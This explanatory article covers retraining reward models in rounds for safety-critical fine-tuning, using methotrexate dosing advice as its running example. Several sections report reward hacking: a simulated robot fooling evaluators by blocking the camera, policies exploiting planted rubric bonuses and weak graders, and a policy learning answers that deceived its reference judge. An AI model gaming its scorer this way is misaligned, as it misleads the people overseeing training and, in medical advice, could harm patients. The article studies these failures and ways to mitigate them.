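# Retraining reward models in rounds, with active learning and human validation, for safety-critical fine-tuning

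## Reward models, human labels and safety-critical fine-tuning

A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers train it on a limited set of human choices between outputs, then use its scores to fine-tune a large language model. Fine-tuning changes the language model's outputs, but the human choices behind the scores stay the same, so developers who want to keep relying on the scores gather new choices and retrain the reward model in rounds. Where mistakes could hurt people, they may add active learning, which involves calculating which outputs are most worth having a person review, and human validation, in which experts judge outputs that were not used in training.

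Fine-tuning follows pretraining, a much larger stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Predicting text is a different goal from helping a user. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch and adds that, for many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula to train on. Developers usually begin to reduce this mismatch with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate answers that people wrote. Imitation is limited because good answers are expensive to write and there is rarely one correct text for qualities like safety or tone, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

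In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The language model in this role is called the policy, meaning a source of outputs that produces some answers to a given prompt more often than others.

### From comparisons to scores

A policy that gives advice on drug doses might be asked about methotrexate for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Output A recommends a low dose once a week, and output B recommends the same dose every day. Some cancer treatments use methotrexate daily, but doctors prescribe it once a week for autoimmune diseases, and for this patient the daily dose could be fatal. The European Medicines Agency's *Methotrexate Article 31 referral public assessment report* describes serious overdoses, some of them fatal, in people who mistakenly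 took the drug daily instead of weekly. A pharmacist who reads both outputs and picks A has supplied one comparison, meaning a person's choice between two outputs for the same prompt.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, because people gave comparisons far more consistently. They also explained that reinforcement learning needs so many judgements that having a person make all of them would be prohibitively expensive. OpenAI's later paper on summarising text, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports a training run of one million summaries, each scored by a reward model that generalised from the 64,832 human comparisons in the project's main dataset.

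To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the exponent is −1 and the probability is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. For the methotrexate pair, 73% is much too low, because a competent pharmacist would pick the weekly dose nearly every time. A probability of 99% requires a score gap of about 4.6 points.

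Training fits the scores to the comparisons by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the pharmacist chose A and 1.31 if the pharmacist chose B. An algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons. This widens the gap between scores where the model scored the chosen option only slightly higher, and narrows or reverses the gap where it scored the rejected option higher.

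The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the data as well as 2 and 1. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, so they cannot on their own establish where "acceptable" begins on the scale. This matters for dose advice because if the pharmacist picks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers, the reward model learns that this answer is better than the other, but not whether anyone should follow it.

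### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the policy trains to raise its score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an output y, the quantity to maximise is:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces y, π_start(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_start(y|x), averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved. If the starting model wrote an answer once in 1,000 attempts and the policy now writes it once in 50, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the answer loses 0.3 points.

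*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some support. A large β therefore wastes part of what the reward model has learned, while a small β risks overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output.

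### What makes fine-tuning safety-critical

Stiennon and colleagues developed the method on summaries of internet posts, and noted that a summariser's invented facts carry little risk and are easy to spot. They expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to become "more subtle and safety-critical". Fine-tuning is safety-critical when the policy's errors are rare and severe, and often only a specialist can recognise them.

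A random sample of answers can miss rare but serious errors. Pharmacy researchers class accidental methotrexate overdose as a "never event", meaning it should be entirely preventable, and *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* cites a US error rate of 0.4% of packages dispensed. If a policy confused weekly with daily dosing in 0.4% of its methotrexate answers, a random sample of 100 would contain no example of the error about two times in three. A reward model trained on such a sample could fit every comparison without learning anything about the error.

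Potentially severe errors in AI medical advice are more common than "rare" suggests. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the NOHARM benchmark, built from 100 real cases that physicians had referred to specialists. The researchers made 1,000 variants of these cases and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Across the models and clinical tools in the main analysis, advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Pairwise labels are poorly suited to catching omissions, because if both outputs lack the test, choosing between them gives no information about it. People also check less carefully when a system is usually right.

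The need for specialists is clearest when wrong answers look competent. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six free chatbots, run between July and September 2025, on three antibiotic-dosing cases involving kidney failure. Agreement with the literature averaged 63%, and a user who asked the same chatbot again sometimes got a daily dose several times larger. In one answer, for a 10 kg toddler on continuous kidney replacement therapy (a form of dialysis), Claude applied standard equations correctly for several steps. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, where the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg, and misstated the hourly rate per kilogram by a factor of ten. Those systems are more than a year old and three cases are few, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. The lasting problem is that a reader in a hurry sees equations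 and a confident conclusion, and may miss the error.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Comparisons from such raters would train a reward model to give high scores to persuasive mistakes, and the policy would learn to produce more of them.

### Rubrics and mechanical checks

Some tasks need no learned reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against tests, and the result can be used as the reward. These checks work only where a verifiable right answer is available, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes explicit. For dose advice, they can verify the arithmetic, and a few lines of code would have caught the tenfold error in the meropenem answer. They can't verify a judgement about how much drug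 a particular patient's kidneys will clear, where even experts often give a range instead of a single dose, as Hambrick and colleagues observe.

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria against which a person or a model grades an output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called explicit aggregation, in which a second language model decides whether the output meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The paper uses weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

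An imaginary methotrexate rubric using those weights might require the answer to specify weekly dosing (essential), warn about overdose (important), ask about the patient's other medicines (important) and use plain language (optional). An answer that recommends daily dosing, which could be fatal, but meets the other three criteria would score 1.7 out of 2.7, or 0.63. Developers can give the critical item more weight or make it a condition for any reward, but someone has to know in advance which item is critical.

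Rubrics let a developer see which criterion an answer failed, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a number. Shan and Shao (2026) put this contrast at the centre of the case for rubrics in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a drawback, a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier, which here is the model that does the grading. Rubrics therefore suit tasks where experts can spell out what a good answer contains and a grading model can recognise it. They also need a source of expert knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers, 32.0% when the language model had no reference answers,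 and 34.8% with rubrics written by humans.

Developers can use a learned reward model wherever qualified people can tell which of two outputs is better, even if those people would struggle to list their reasons beforehand. The model needs many comparisons, and it can end up rewarding superficial features such as length. Developers can also combine methods, using code to check arithmetic, a rubric for known hazards and a learned reward model for the rest.

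### The steps of a round

One round of retraining runs as follows:

1. Developers sample outputs from the current policy.
2. They select some of these outputs, and people with suitable expertise compare them.
3. They retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
4. They retrain the policy against the new scores, with the KL penalty in place.
5. They test the result on a validation set (human-labelled outputs that never enter training), and people decide whether to keep, revert or deploy it.

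### From backflips to instructions

The modern form of the loop dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The same announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object.

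The 2017 experiments gave a reason to repeat labelling during training. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start, results were poor. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to language, training models to summarize Reddit posts. They alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the comparisons collected so far. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised learning.

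*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the approach to general requests, with about 40 contractors as labellers. To get more from each sitting, the researchers asked a labeller to rank four to nine outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The resulting model, InstructGPT, became the default language model in OpenAI's commercial service in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. The InstructGPT paper notes that developers can repeat the labelling and retraining continuously, but most of its comparisons came from the supervised models that preceded reinforcement learning, and only some from policies already trained against a reward model.

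## Why a fixed reward model becomes unreliable

The case for retraining in rounds is that a reward model trained on an earlier model's outputs, as InstructGPT's mostly was, stops being a reliable guide if the policy trains against it for long enough. The argument has four steps:

1. A reward model's scores are accurate only near its training data, meaning for outputs that resemble the ones people compared.
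2. Optimisation, which here means training the policy to raise its score, moves the outputs away from that data.
3. Optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates.
4. So a policy that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model reaches a point where higher scores go with worse outputs.

Experiments support steps 1 to 3, with some exceptions. Step 4 needs an extra assumption, because an overrated output can still be better than the one it replaced.

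### Accuracy near the training data

Testing the argument requires reference judgements, which researchers treat as correct, at many points during training. Human labels are too expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, then used the large model's scores as the reference.

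With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller reward models did barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one pass, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A reward model's scores can therefore be poor even on outputs similar to those it was trained on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar setup, and its reward models reached only 60% to 75% accuracy on validation pairs.

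Even a reward model that predicts well on the distribution that produced its training pairs is not guaranteed to behave well on the distribution that the optimised policy produces, as Liu and colleagues note in their statistical review. A different group, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), demonstrated this gap in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained two kinds of grader to imitate a reference model, one that gave a score directly and one that reasoned first. This training greatly narrowed the difference between the graders on a fixed test set, but they had very different effects when used to train policies. Policies trained against the direct graders earned rising scores from them and falling scores from the reference model. Policies trained against the reasoning graders also scored well with the reference model, but only by learning to write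 answers that deceived it.

### Movement away from the data

A policy's outputs shift during reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the policy's KL distance from its starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But they point out that KL distance is a crude guide to what has changed. A policy can drift far in style with no effect on quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

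In the methotrexate example, suppose the starting policy recommends the fatal daily dose once in 1,000 answers and the trained policy does so once in 50. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL distance is only about 0.04 nats. KL distance often reaches several nats during ordinary training, so this twentyfold increase in a deadly error would be very hard to notice from the KL distance alone.

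*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu et al., AAAI 2025) provides more direct evidence that scores degrade. Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the reward model's scores. The differences shrank towards zero as the policy trained, which they interpreted as the reward model losing its ability to tell answers apart. That is probably part of the explanation, but their diversity measurements show that answers also became much more alike during reinforcement learning. Some of the shrinkage may be correct, since similar answers should get similar scores.

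### Whether training finds the overrated outputs

It is easier to check whether a policy learns to exploit a scorer's mistakes when those mistakes are known in advance, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added some in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: particular words, blessings, self-praise or a set format. They tried each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

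In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the planted bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the rewarded features on those tasks, so training had little to reinforce. They also found that exploitation began sooner when a feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. This is worrying for medical advice because the features most likely to accompany good answers, such as thoroughness and a professional tone, also make wrong answers harder to spot.

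### From overrated to worse

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case where step 4 fails. If a reward model's score always equals true quality plus the same constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

Random noise isn't enough to make step 4 true either. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be, on average, only 2 points better than average, with noise accounting for the other 2. Average quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

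Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the outputs move away from the training comparisons. This is called extremal Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping.

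So the argument for retraining depends on the empirical claim that reward models usually have errors of this kind that training can reach. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the rise and fall in quality "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is more cautious and cites an analysis of choosing among sampled answers, where quality can also improve throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on conditions.

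### Overfitting and distribution shift

Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a reward model learns quirks of its training comparisons, such as one labeller's fondness for bullet points. Overfitting can happen even if no policy is trained against the reward model's scores. Developers can detect it by testing the reward model on new comparisons of outputs from the same source as the training data.

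Plain distribution shift means that the outputs differ from the reward model's training data for any reason. For example, a hospital might start sending questions about children to a system whose reward model was trained only on comparisons about adults. The scores would become less accurate, but the errors would not necessarily favour one kind of answer.

Under overoptimisation, overrated answers accumulate because training reinforces answers that score too high and discards those that score too low. Developers have to compare scores with reference judgements at several points in the policy's training to detect this, because a single test beforehand cannot reveal it. Overfitting, distribution shift and overoptimisation also worsen one another. An overfitted reward model gives the policy more errors to exploit, and as the policy changes, so does the distribution of answers the reward model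 has to score.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall under reinforcement learning and under best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They wrote d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the reference score, which they set to zero for the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

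best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues connect a with ordinary noise and attribute b mostly to extremal error.

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, where the slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. The gain then falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and to zero at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the selected answers have lower reference scores than the starting policy's ordinary answers.

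These values are only for illustration. A peak at d = 5 corresponds to 25 nats, and best-of-n would need roughly 200 billion answers per prompt to reach it. The real experiments used up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats (d = 3.2). They were still a demanding test of the formula, because the researchers had chosen it using data from at most 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for larger numbers of answers.

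Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality declined later. Policy size made little difference, and quality peaked at almost the same KL distance for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with quality judged by GPT-4.

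### Medical rubrics with weak and strong graders

The 2022 experiments used general instructions and a reward model as the reference. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in medicine and science, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric. They trained their main policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts.

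Each run used one of two graders. A reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also judged the answers but never supplied rewards. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed on about 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. From this list they calculated an exploitation rate:

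exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10, and all three judges reject those that make up 4 of that weight, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits separates what the policy is currently learning from what it could already do. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit makes the measure conservative.

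Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the policy was newly getting credit for was wrong according to all three judges. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

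HealthBench scores confirmed that the policy trained with the weak grader was getting worse. Its score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in their table give about 20%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

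The graders made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, and accepted text on the right topic without checking the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

A stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubric. The researchers asked the panel to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

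The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more incorrect claims. Even an expert who can list what a good answer about methotrexate should mention can't list every false statement an answer might include.

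The HealthBench result for the strong grader is also less reassuring because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and judging with a rubric gave different results from judging without one. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench's questions, the trained model's rubric scores rose, but judges without the rubrics rated it slightly lower overall, by 0.24 points. The decline may have been smaller here because HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults.

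The study's main weakness is that models supplied the reference judgements. In a separate check, the panel's verdicts matched those of medical and science experts about as well as human graders match each other on similar benchmarks, but that check used different rubrics and answers. The researchers also trained only once per configuration, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

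### A stronger KL penalty

One way to limit harmful movement away from the training data is to raise β, the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping early. Policies with different penalties reached the same reference score at the same KL distance, though the researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a β of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but significantly reduced performance.

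Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because of drawbacks like this, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A strong penalty also preserves the starting model's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Training happened to make those answers rarer, but raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards its original mix of answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

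Ackermann and colleagues propose a different restraint, which penalises the policy for moving towards answers where a small change produces a large change in score. They argue that the errors a policy exploits often occur there. This penalty worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments. They have not shown that it keeps the policy away from broad regions where the scores are consistently wrong, and a reward model that overrates every confident answer might have that kind of error.

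If a penalty amounts to early stopping, developers could instead stop training at the right moment, provided they can recognise it. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and calculate the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end. Because the signal is based on the rubric, it cannot detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

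### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. They hoped the models would make different mistakes, so that if one overrated an answer, the others would not. They tried combining the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant, λ.

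Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the variance is 4, so the penalised score is 1 when λ is 0.5. Suppose also that all five models give another answer 2.5. Training on the mean would favour the first answer, which one model has probably overrated. Training on the lowest score or the penalised score would favour the second.

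To imitate human disagreement, the researchers also ran tests with 25% of the labels flipped. Under best-of-n sampling, the lowest-score and penalised methods showed no overoptimisation with or without the flipped labels, but taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. This penalty did not notably reduce performance.

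This is the strongest result for any remedy that needs no new labels, but it comes from small models, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters. Ensembles also don't protect against errors that all their members share, and such errors are a real danger when the members train on the same comparisons. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers periodically retrain the reward models.

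### MetaRM

Dou and colleagues tried to restore the reward model's ability to tell new answers apart without collecting new human labels. Their method, MetaRM, samples several answers to each prompt from the latest policy and temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread their scores further apart. It then measures the adjusted model's loss on the original human comparisons and uses that loss to update the original model. In effect, the reward model learns most from old comparisons that also help it separate the new answers.

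The researchers repeated this for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy. On questions testing helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the supervised starting model 39% of the time after round 1, 62% after round 2, 73% after round 3 and 67% after round 4. Most of the other comparisons were ties. Harmlessness also peaked in round 3, and summarisation peaked in round 4 before falling in round 5. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so any single decline could be due to chance, but results declined after a peak on all three tasks, and human evaluators saw the same pattern.

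This limit is to be expected, because spreading scores apart does not reveal which answer deserves the higher one. If the policy starts making a kind of error that is absent from the old comparisons, MetaRM might separate the right answer from the wrong one but give the wrong one the higher score. Dou and colleagues showed that accuracy held up on the original validation set, but that result cannot rule out this failure.

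### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric gives the policy an unchanging target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the target by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

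GPT-4o-mini graded an 8-billion-parameter policy during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference scores. Without dropout, the reference score on a hard version of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Removing half of the criteria raised the average reference score late in training, between steps 400 and 600, by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best score at any point in training rose only from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine, and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. Most of the benefit therefore came from a slower decline, and a developer who knew when to stop training could have gained much of that benefit without removing criteria. In science, scores still fell by 16 to 18 points after their peak. Yang and colleagues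 ran each condition once, although they saw broadly similar effects in smaller models.

Dropout can remove safety-critical criteria from the reward. At a 50% rate, the criterion that requires weekly methotrexate dosing would be missing about half the time, so developers would probably want to exempt such criteria. Dropout also cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, so it does not fix incomplete rubrics.

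### What new labels could add

Unlike these remedies, retraining adds new human judgements of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much this might help. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. This is about 0.7 when b = 0.1, d = 5 and k = 4.

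The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the stages became very short. It also predicts that retraining will not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test retraining themselves, but Wolf and colleagues later did so over four rounds.

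## What happens in a retraining round

A retraining round gives the reward model fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but developers also have to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. They can keep or discard the old comparisons, the old reward models and the policy they have already trained. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices in the first systematic study of overoptimisation across rounds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

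### The algorithm

Wolf and colleagues' version of the loop keeps the usual order of sampling, labelling and retraining. Only the latest policy writes new outputs, two for each prompt, because the outputs of earlier policies already have labels. Once the new batch of comparisons is ready, the round continues with three choices:

1. The developers combine the new batch with earlier ones, or set the earlier ones aside. They train a new reward model on the result, starting from the same pretrained checkpoint every time.
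2. They decide whether the policy will train against this reward model alone or against some combination of all the reward models so far.
3. They choose the parameters from which the policy will start, and then train it.

Suppose half of the starting policy's methotrexate answers recommend daily dosing. In round 1, pharmacists pick the weekly answers, the reward model learns to score them higher, and training removes nearly all the daily ones. But warnings also score well, so the policy learns to add more of them, and in some answers the dose is now hard to find among paragraphs of warnings. The round 1 comparisons included no answers like these. In round 2, the pharmacists see them and reject them, so the next reward model can score them lower.

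If the developers then discard the comparisons from round 1, the reward model has almost no training examples that contrast weekly with daily dosing, because the policy has stopped writing the daily version. The reward model could then lose its ability to tell the two apart, which was the most important thing it had learned.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues needed reference judgements throughout training, so they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers, much as Gao and colleagues had done. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. Each round used 1,000 general instructions from the public AlpacaFarm dataset, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. Every 300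 steps, they tested the policy on 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

When the researchers pooled all comparisons and restarted the policy from the original checkpoint each time, the gap between the reward model's scores and the reference scores narrowed from round to round. The policy also reached higher reference scores at the same KL distance. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method they tried.

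The researchers also compared the full distributions of reward model scores and reference scores, because averages did not show all of the remaining problem and a policy learns most from the highest-scoring outputs. In every round, the two distributions grew more alike at first, then separated again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

More rounds might not close the gap. Ideally, the process would settle on a stable reward model, one that doesn't change when developers optimise a policy against it and retrain it on that policy's outputs. A theorem guarantees this convergence under certain conditions, including that a small change to the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in the scores can lead to a very different policy.

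The experiment also pushed policies much further than developers normally would. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), and some policies moved more than 200 nats from their starting point. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) cites a figure equivalent to just over 25 nats for training runs at Anthropic in 2022. Distances for different models and answer lengths aren't strictly comparable, but differences that appear only at 100 or 200 nats may matter little in practice.

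### Which comparisons to train on

Wolf and colleagues compared three training sets for the reward model. By round 4, the first contained all 4,000 comparisons collected so far, the second contained only the latest 1,000, and the third contained 1,000 drawn equally from all four rounds.

Pooling gave the best reference scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds scored slightly higher than using the latest batch. Much of pooling's advantage probably comes from having four times as many comparisons, since Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation within a single round.

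The reward model trained only on the latest batch is a better test of whether fresh labels help. In round 4 it had no more comparisons than in round 1, but they came from a policy that had already been through three rounds. Beyond about 200 nats, the policy from round 1 fell below zero on the reference model's scale, while the policy from round 4 stayed above it. New comparisons therefore helped more than the same number of old ones, although this configuration was run with only four seeds.

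### Which reward model to optimise

Developers who have trained four reward models could use only the newest, average the four scores for each output, take the lowest score, or average the models' parameters to make a single model. Averaging scores or taking the lowest requires running every reward model on every output, which takes more compute with each round. Averaging parameters avoids this because only one model has to run.

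Wolf and colleagues tested reward models of 70 million parameters and found that averaging the scores or parameters of models from different rounds had no significant benefit over using the newest model alone. One likely reason is that the older models were not trained on recent outputs. If a new trick first appears in the policy's outputs in round 3, the reward models from rounds 1 to 3 were all trained before anyone had labelled it, and they are three of the four models averaged in round 4. In the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, by contrast, all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

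Combining models worked better when the models were larger. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by round 4 both came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

Taking the lowest score is especially attractive for safety. If the first reward model learned to score daily methotrexate very low and a later one forgot, the lowest score would still be low. Developers would first have to put the models on a common scale, since comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

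### Where the policy restarts

The simplest option is to return to the original supervised checkpoint in every round. This throws away the previous round's policy training and keeps only what the reward model has learned. Developers can instead continue from the latest policy, or start from a point in between by mixing parameters:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · latest policy

If a parameter was 0.2 at the start of the last round and 0.6 at the end, an η of 0.5 would start the next round at 0.4. With an η of 1, the policy continues from where the last round ended.

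Restarting policies from the original checkpoint was the most reliable option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised early and did not recover. Their average reference score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4, while policies that restarted from the original checkpoint improved every round with comparisons sampled in the same way. Policies that started from a point between the two versions improved steadily on average, particularly with the larger reward models, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

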